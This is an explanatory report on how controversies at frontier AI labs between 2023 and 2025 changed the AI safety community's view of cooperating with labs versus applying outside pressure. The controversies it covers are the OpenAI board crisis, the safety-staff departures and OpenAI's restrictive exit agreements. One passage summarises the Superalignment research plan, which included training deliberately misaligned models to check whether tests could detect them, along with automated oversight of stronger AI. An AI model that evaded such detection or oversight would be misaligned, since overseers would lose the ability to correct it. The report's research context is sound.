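# How controversies at frontier AI labs from 2023 to 2025 changed the safety community's view of outside pressure

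## Why did the safety community cooperate with AI labs before November 2023?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, policy staff, funders and forum writers who work on the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Many of its members came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, or through LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The companies that concern them most are the frontier labs, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable general AI models.

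Until late 2023, most of the safety community tried to reduce the danger from AI by working with the labs. Its members took jobs in the labs, gave them money, advised their leaders in private and asked them for voluntary commitments. People in the field often call this cooperative strategy the "inside game". The alternative is outside pressure, or the "outside game", which uses law, courts, the press, watchdogs, elections or protest to make it harder for a lab to refuse. Public campaigning is the part of outside pressure that seeks mass support, through demonstrations, petitions, volunteer lobbying and advertising. People use the labels loosely. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, for instance, also counts quiet work in governments and think tanks as inside game. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), a wish to be taken seriously also made the community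 wary of campaigning.

Between November 2023 and 2025, five controversies challenged the safety community's strategy of cooperating with AI labs: a boardroom crisis at OpenAI, the departure of many of its safety staff, its restrictive exit agreements, the labs' positions on California's AI safety bill SB 1047, and the weakening of published safety commitments. How much these controversies changed the community's view depends on what its members believed beforehand and how many already disagreed with the strategy.

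### The argument for staying friendly

People later cited Scott Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) for its account of the cooperative position. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, which has many readers in the safety community. He noted that safety researchers belonged to the same social circle as the people building ever stronger AI, and that two of the largest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI. He found this odd because people who think a technology might end the world could be expected to treat its makers as Greenpeace treats oil companies.

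Alexander's explanation was partly historical. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written about the dangers of superintelligence long before the subject was popular. OpenAI's founders presented their company as a safeguard against dangerous AI. Safety researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and by Alexander's account most of the $580 million it had raised came from effective altruists and people with similar ideas. Because the community had founded and financed the labs, campaigning against them would have meant opposing friends and former colleagues.

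The friendship also had practical benefits. The labs paid for safety teams and let them study the newest models. Good relations helped with hiring too, because the field recruits from among AI researchers. Most of them felt neutral or mildly positive about safety, and Alexander feared that an attack on their work would turn them into enemies. The friendship also gave safety researchers a hearing with lab leaders, who were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had spoken of slowing down as superintelligence came near. Open hostility put these benefits at risk, and Alexander saw little to gain from it.

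Alexander also argued that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to companies that responded to shame, which in 2022 meant the three labs with safety in their culture. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety, and perhaps later to China. He illustrated the choice with invented dates, in which superintelligence came from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He conceded that the answer could change if a slowdown delayed superintelligence by thirty years instead of four. The argument therefore depends on how long the delay would be and how much more careless the next developer would be, neither of which anyone knew.

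Alexander also considered government regulation, either through a broad coalition or through rules that the largest companies might welcome because they would burden smaller rivals. The community could help the labs draft such rules, so even regulation could come from good relations with the labs.

Many readers took the essay as Alexander's own judgment against slowing AI. In *Open Thread 268* (2023), he asked them to stop citing him as an authority for that position. He had wanted to describe the state of the discussion, and was "not against" slowing AI. The essay is good evidence of the reasons circulating in 2022, but much weaker evidence of how many people found them convincing.

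In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reported that people in her corner of the community had dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI and treated it as almost taboo. She warned that she had only one person's view of a large field. She objected in particular to the idea that urging caution meant "defecting" against friends in the labs. She argued that many AI researchers accept that the risk is real, so caution serves them too, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world undisturbed. If safety advocates feared retaliation, she argued, they should say so rather than call it a duty of loyalty.

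Grace also took on the argument from competition, using a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and there is a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each side 10. If the world survives and only one side has built, it takes 10 units from the other. Her rules give these expected payoffs to the side that is choosing:

| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
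|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

The best move is to copy the opponent, racing if the other side will race whatever happens and holding back if it will hold back. If the chance of disaster is low enough, building always pays off, as in an ordinary arms race, and if the chance is high enough, building never does. Grace stressed that the numbers were made up. She argued that calling the situation a race depends on assumptions about the odds and the rival, whereas much of the community had treated the race as a fact.

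### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The clearest case of cooperation is a grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no equity.

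OpenAI, then still a non-profit, had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with this larger proposal. It expected the benefits to come mainly from the partnership and only secondarily from how OpenAI used the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have "far more influence over how things play out" than groups that worked on risk alone.

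Following that reasoning, the funder gave OpenAI eight times as much as it gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups devoted to AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) records the institute's grant, made later the same year, as $3.75 million over three years, the same length as OpenAI's.

Critics immediately objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it benefited because the field's most prominent funder had vouched for it as a safety project. On this reading, the two organizations influenced each other, and Open Philanthropy had paid to lend OpenAI its reputation.

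Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI, which it disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties make frank conversation easy, which was the purpose of the partnership, but they also make it harder for a funder to conclude that the partnership has failed.

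Open Philanthropy proposed judging its partnership with OpenAI by whether it had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. On an EA Forum page, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one respondent with knowledge of the arrangement wrote that a single director's influence is hard to establish, and that Karnofsky had encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance. The respondent also rejected the idea that OpenAI owed its existence to the grant. Both points are plausible, but they mean that people outside the boardroom had little way to check what the $30 million grant had achieved.

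### What the strategy took for granted

The cooperative strategy rested on assumptions about how labs behave. This report divides them into four to sort the later controversies. Neither Alexander nor Open Philanthropy published such a list.

1. Formal governance can restrain a lab. A board seat is worth having only if the board can overrule the company's managers when it matters. The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 put this to the test.
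2. Staff can change a lab from inside, and would speak up if they could not. The safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI embodied the hope, and their silence reassured outsiders. The departures of 2024, and the discovery that OpenAI's exit agreements barred leavers from criticising it, bore on both parts.
3. Labs will accept regulation. Alexander's idea of rules drafted with the companies' help depends on it, and the fight over SB 1047 gave the labs an actual bill to support or oppose.
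4. Labs will keep voluntary promises. In Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), he noted that OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind had promised to spend their lead on safety when the time was right, promises he found believable to varying degrees. Later the labs published safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do on finding them, and then revised them.

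These assumptions can fail separately. A company whose board is powerless might still obey a good law, and a company that breaks its promises might still employ researchers who do useful work. Even if all four assumptions failed, that would not settle the case for protest. Alexander's argument from competition depends on the friendly labs being more careful than their rivals, so evidence that they are careless weakens it. But the part about China would hold even if every American lab had behaved badly.

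### Dissent in 2023

Distrust of the labs was common before the first of the five controversies. In February 2023 OpenAI published its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level. Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the statement to a splendid pledge on climate change from ExxonMobil, full of promises about what the company would do once the problem became real. He called the statement very good but complained that OpenAI neither apologised for its past conduct nor planned to change its present conduct. Akash (2023) shared the essay on the EA Forum in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, where Geoffrey Miller commented that effective altruists might have to "set aside our all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat the companies themselves as the danger.

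Later in March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They cited OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

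Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, counted more than 1,000 signatories to the open letter on the day of its release, and the total later passed 31,000. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, and The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers on the list. According to Alexander, the letter was a compromise that almost nobody supported as written, and people signed it to express quite different positions. Still, many leading researchers had signed a public demand on the labs, backed by a threat of legal restrictions, eight months before the board crisis.

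Organised protest began that spring. Three groups with similar names recur in the years that followed:

- PauseAI is an international network that Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023 to campaign lawfully for a halt to frontier AI development, starting, as PauseAI's *About Us* relates, with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.
- PauseAI US is a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on animal welfare, and PauseAI gives January 2024 as the date of its registration in California.
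- Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started in 2024 after Elmore, as she told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, expelled them for wanting to break the law, seeks a permanent ban on AGI through non-violent civil disobedience.

In September 2023 the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, hosted a debate about an AI pause. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited researchers and advocates to write essays, and Alexander summarised them in October. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

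Alexander sorted the views on a pause into five groups. The simplest was the open letter's request for a six-month pause, which the organisers could not find anyone to defend. Critics said that chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress would jump when it ended, and that developers who ignored the request would have caught up. Others preferred to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most informative models to study, and to make it no longer than the leading labs' head start. David Manheim wanted to stop until governments had built a regulator comparable to the FDA. Rob Bensinger defended a total halt because he thought a sufficiently capable system could deceive any regulator.

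Nora Belrose opposed all of these. She predicted that a pause would drive research to less scrupulous countries, lead to illegal labs and deprive safety researchers of the advanced models they need. In the comments on her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she added that she would oppose even a global pause that worked, because a world authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, since people who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, while people who did not were mostly open to evidence that particular systems were safe. Alexander ended up willing to try a pause tied to regulation or timed for the dangerous moment.

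Elmore addressed the question of whom to persuade. In her essay for the debate, "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public", she argued that the community relied on the inside game because only insiders would listen when most people regarded AI risk as science fiction. ChatGPT had changed that, and most Americans now favoured slowing down, according to polls. Public support would give legislators a counterweight to industry lobbying. It would also help insiders, since an outside group that wants to test a lab's models has more bargaining power if the lab fears public anger.

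She took her model from animal welfare, where one organisation may both negotiate with meat companies and picket them, and where more radical activists make its demands look moderate. She told those worried about losing the labs' goodwill that it was worth less than they supposed, because the companies did not need the community and had little reason beyond kindness to do what it asked. She predicted that if nothing changed, the community would keep helping the labs without gaining most of the influence it hoped for in return. She worried most that a party or politician would adopt the cause and turn half the country against it, though she expected AI to become a partisan subject anyway. She had acted on her argument that month by leading a protest at Meta's San Francisco office.

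The essay has the highest score of any contribution to the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, with 263 points by mid-2026 compared with 141 for Belrose's. This is only suggestive, because forum members can go on voting for years and may upvote a post because it is worth reading. Tone also seems to have mattered. In "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", posted in late October, Connor Leahy, the head of an AI start-up, accused safety researchers of hiding their real beliefs from the public. That post has a score of minus 5.

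Karnofsky gave his own view of a pause in *We're Not Ready* (2023), published on 27 October, two days after Leahy gave his and three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. He wrote that transformative AI could come soon and that the world was unprepared for it. He had nonetheless spent much of the previous few months helping to get labs to adopt "responsible scaling policies", an early form of voluntary safety framework. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

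## What did the OpenAI board crisis show about formal control of a lab?

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later they agreed to take him back. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but they gave way because nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's main investor, had offered to hire them. Supporters of the cooperative strategy had treated seats on this board as a way to influence the lab, and they now had to reconsider how much influence a seat gave.

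### The board's powers

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a commercial company under the non-profit's control to raise billions of dollars for computing power and give staff equity. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the non-profit. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of its mission, came before their financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

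This gave the directors unusual freedom to act without investors' agreement if they lost confidence in the chief executive. Piedmont Exedra reported that Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. Safety advocates also had reason for optimism because some of the directors shared their concerns. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the board as part of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, was still a member in 2019. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined in 2021, and OpenAI (2021) presented her appointment as a step towards deploying AI safely.

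The board's power to restrain Altman depended on who sat on it. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist during the crisis, testified about this in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession, leaving six by November 2023. Four of them, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, made up a majority without Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

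### From 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in their work. The directors gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned.

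Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. The directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI had said it would be willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values if this would avoid a dangerous race. Sutskever opposed the merger with Anthropic, while the other directors were more favourable. The talks soon ended because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

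On Sunday the directors refused to reinstate Altman and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, in Murati's place. The same day, Microsoft promised jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. By the end of Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three outside directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed too, after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal. Meanwhile, some OpenAI investors were looking for legal ways to force the board to reverse its decision.

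The directors agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the news was public by Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft could now send a non-voting observer. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman said the company had not lost a single employee.

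The old directors got two concessions in return. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened.

### Why the directors acted

Toner gave her fullest public explanation six months later, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She gave four examples:

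- The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
- He several times gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge whether those processes worked.
- After Toner co-wrote a research paper that seemed critical of OpenAI and kinder to Anthropic, he lied to other directors in order to push her off the board.

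In October 2023, Toner said, two executives told the directors that they, too, could not trust Altman, and supplied screenshots. The directors decided that they could not supervise anything if their main source of information was unreliable. They told almost nobody before firing him, because they expected him to do everything in his power to stop them.

Toner's examples vary in strength. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter but doubts that this was misconduct. The underlying model had been publicly available since March 2022, nobody had foreseen how popular the chatbot would be, and no known rule required Altman to inform the board. Sutskever's deposition complicates her account of the paper she published. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and at one point he told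 Altman that he would support removing her. Her claim about safety processes matters most to the safety community, but she gave no details that would let an outsider check it.

Other witnesses supported the general charge. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed this at the 2026 trial of Musk's case, where McCauley testified that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Altman rejected the accusation. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told the jury he believed he was honest.

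For the review that the new board had promised, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had rushed the decision without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. After receiving the findings, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

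Readers should treat the summary with some caution. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. OpenAI did not release the full report, so readers cannot see how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. But Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence.

WilmerHale's conclusion that safety was not the cause is compatible with Toner's account. She complained that the directors could no longer rely on what Altman told them, including about safety. She did not say that they had found a dangerous product. Neither account supports the assumption, common at the time, that worried directors had tried to stop a particular technology.

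### How the company defeated its board

The agreements that gave OpenAI's Charter priority determined whose interests should prevail inside the lab, but they could not stop anyone from leaving. A lab's value lies mostly in its researchers, its computing power and the money to pay for both, and in November 2023 all of these could go elsewhere.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. A researcher who resigns in protest usually loses a salary, colleagues and access to the newest models. But Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI with hardware and had pledged to invest as much as $13 billion in it, offered to hire the whole team together. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would back Altman at either company. Microsoft stood to benefit whichever way the dispute ended, so the directors had little to bargain with.

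Employees also had money at stake. Toner recalled that some were about to make a great deal from a tender offer, in which they could sell their shares to investors. If OpenAI collapsed, those shares could be worth little. She said staff heard very early that either Altman would return at once with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. Many of them also liked their work and their teams. Once most of the staff seemed ready to go, even an employee who agreed with the directors had little reason to stay.

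The 747 signatures are poor evidence of what the staff thought of Altman. Toner said that some employees feared retaliation if they opposed him and he returned. No one knows how many of them would have moved to Microsoft, either. One person with knowledge of the negotiations told reporters on the Monday that the board was prepared to find out, but it gave way the next day.

The directors could still have let OpenAI fall apart, as Toner's remark to the executives implied. But if several hundred researchers had resumed the same work at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no non-profit board above it, the directors would have given up control of the research without stopping it. Sutskever changed sides to save the company. According to CTech, he testified that he had expected OpenAI to be destroyed otherwise.

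### The call for gentle pushback

Soon after Altman's return, an anonymous writer on the EA Forum urged the safety community to push back gently against OpenAI, or preferably against Altman. The writer argued that safety advocates had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade winning OpenAI's goodwill, and had avoided useful work that might look hostile, because they wrongly believed that board seats would give them influence. The figures are roughly right, although "nearly a decade" overstates the time, since OpenAI was not yet eight years old and Open Philanthropy's grant dated from 2017.

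The writer noted that Microsoft, the employees and Altman's supporters on social media had all affected the outcome because they were willing to use pressure. Safety advocates should keep cooperating where they could, but they should also be able to impose a cost on a company that treated them badly. The post proposed four ways to start:

- An open letter about Altman's conduct, with prominent signatories and thousands of others.
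- A detailed investigation of the allegations against him, by a volunteer or a paid firm.
- Encouraging officials to scrutinise OpenAI and Microsoft more closely.
- Social pressure, in the form of frank conversations with friends at OpenAI who had signed the employees' letter before they knew why the board had acted.

The writer would not lead any of this in public because their job was to be a friendly face of AI safety. They suspected others were in the same position. If so, the cooperative strategy was keeping some of its own critics quiet.

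The first commenter advised against the plan and said the community should pick easier fights. They argued that Altman was a very experienced political player who had just outplayed two senior effective altruists, and that a new attack could easily backfire. They also thought some of the proposals were aggressive rather than gentle, and that anyone who wanted to be aggressive should admit it. Another reader was uncomfortable with the idea of investigating one man.

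One reply argued that the directors' defeat did not mean safety advocates would lose in a legislature, because politicians answer to voters, who increasingly wanted regulation. Inside OpenAI, employees' careers and Microsoft's profits had both favoured moving fast. Another commenter went further than the post and wanted to treat the whole industry as an opponent. The post had 86 points and only five comments, so it shows what some members thought but is weak evidence of how many agreed.

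### Was the structure at fault, or the board?

Some people concluded that no board can restrain a frontier lab. OpenAI is good evidence for this, because its structure favoured the directors about as much as founders could arrange. The outside directors held no equity, the investors had accepted in writing that the mission came first, and even WilmerHale agreed that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman. The dismissal still lasted less than a week. The board was also weak before the crisis, if Toner is right that it depended on Altman for information about the company it was meant to supervise.

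Others blamed these particular directors, and much in Sutskever's testimony supports this view. He called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he repeated what she told him about other people without thinking to ask them. He had expected the staff to have no strong feelings about Altman's dismissal. He avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). A board that had checked its evidence, prepared a successor and spoken to Microsoft beforehand would have been harder to defeat.

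The directors acted in secret because consulting staff and investors would have given Altman time to act first. Sutskever shared Toner's fear and kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. But once the directors had voted, secrecy no longer protected them, and they still gave employees only one vague sentence. Meanwhile, McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Toner's examples might have changed some minds that weekend, but she didn't give them in public until Altman had been back for six months.

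Bad preparation probably explains why the board lost so quickly and completely, but even a careful board would have faced Microsoft's offer and employees with shares to sell. With only one case, nobody can say whether better directors would have won. The safest conclusion is that, besides the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, directors need either the support of much of the staff or money and computing power that do not depend on the people they are trying to restrain.

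A third view was that safety advocates should stay out of contests for power. The researcher Richard Ngo later extended this warning to the whole safety community. The attempt to remove Sam Altman did reduce safety advocates' influence. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer seat. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI risk at OpenAI, testified that she had worried about the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience.

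Yet supervising Altman was the directors' job. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a non-profit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Sutskever and D'Angelo had also voted for the dismissal, and D'Angelo kept his seat, so this was not only a revolt by effective altruists. A chief executive can ignore the vote of a director who will never risk a fight, so safety advocates who want to avoid such fights altogether have little reason to seek board seats.

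OpenAI restructured in 2025, but its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still replace the company's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety. Christiano is an alignment researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could help to reduce it. He also wrote that outsiders should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

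## What did the 2024 departures and exit agreements do to the case for working inside labs?

The board crisis reduced safety advocates' influence over OpenAI's management, but many researchers who worried about catastrophic risk still worked there. Their main reasons to stay were that they could do safety work that outsiders lacked the models or computing power to do, and that they could warn everyone else if the company became reckless.

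Events at OpenAI in May 2024 cast doubt on both reasons. The two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, resigned, and one complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Within days, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it.

### The promise of computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they explained that existing alignment methods relied on human supervision, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

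They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They would use AI to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in a model's internal workings. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether their tests could detect them.

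All this needed a lot of computing power ("compute"), which a lab also needs to train and run its products. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. Leike wrote that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

OpenAI's promise of compute was vague. It covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work too. It also gave no timetable. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. It could have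 meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati helped make the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

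OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and his sources, who said they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, were anonymous. Their account is still fairly strong evidence, because several of them agreed on the main point and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. On the loosest reading of its promise, OpenAI had three more years to deliver the compute. But it broke up the team in May 2024, so any remaining compute could only have gone to other researchers.

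The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never returned to work after Sam Altman's reinstatement, and the team lost the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. One source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's budget depended heavily on one executive's standing. If the shortage was there from the beginning, even a co-founder on the board could not get OpenAI to keep a public promise. Both accounts are discouraging for a junior researcher who hopes to change a lab from inside.

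### The resignations

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike then wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company disbanded their team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other research groups. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said the company needed to raise its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make later, stronger models safe.

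In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes offered a possible defence of the reorganisation while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may affect it more than a separate team could. But a separate team has a budget that its leaders can compare with the company's promises. After the reorganisation, it became harder to tell how much OpenAI was spending on the problem of superintelligence.

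Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, also left that spring. He had hoped that OpenAI would become more responsible as it got closer to AGI, but came to believe that it would not. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". By Kahn's count, at least six other safety researchers had left in the months before Leike and Sutskever's departure became news. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left.

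People who resign are likely to be unhappier than people who stay, so their complaints may not represent the whole staff. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the employees he had met were smart, earnest and "dead serious" about getting AI right, although he admitted he had mostly met the ones who cared about safety. He thought it fair for outsiders to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives. Kahn's report bears more on that question than on anyone's sincerity, because the Superalignment researchers could be sincere and still fail to get the chips.

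### How the exit agreements worked

Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, a share of the company's value. Equity "vests" when an employee has worked long enough to own it, and after that it is supposed to be theirs to keep. At OpenAI, the equity came as units, and a long-serving employee's units could be worth millions of dollars.

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained OpenAI's exit agreement for departing employees. According to her report, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, it barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

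The agreement was one of several exit documents that Piper described in a second article a few days later. Under one letter, which Hasnain quoted in part, leavers were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their units. In two cases that Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days, with what might be most of the leaver's wealth at stake. OpenAI offered only equity that the leaver had already earned in return for the promise of silence. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", as Business Insider reported.

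OpenAI could also put pressure on departing employees by restricting sales of their equity. A holding company managed the equity, and its incorporation documents gave it almost unlimited power to take units back or to stop former employees from selling them. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could sell their units only when OpenAI allowed it. Former employees who defied the company could therefore keep their units but be unable to sell them.

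Altman responded that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and invited worried former employees to contact him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

The leaked papers made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Altman had signed the holding company's founding papers on 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know. His signature does not prove this, because a chief executive may sign legal papers without studying them. But the papers show that the threat was part of OpenAI's standard paperwork for years and that senior managers had signed it.

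OpenAI then backed down, telling former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the ban on criticism, would remove it from its standard papers and would release former employees from it. Altman said the company had never carried out its threat, and no one has shown otherwise, but the threat still kept people who believed it quiet.

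### What the earlier silence was worth

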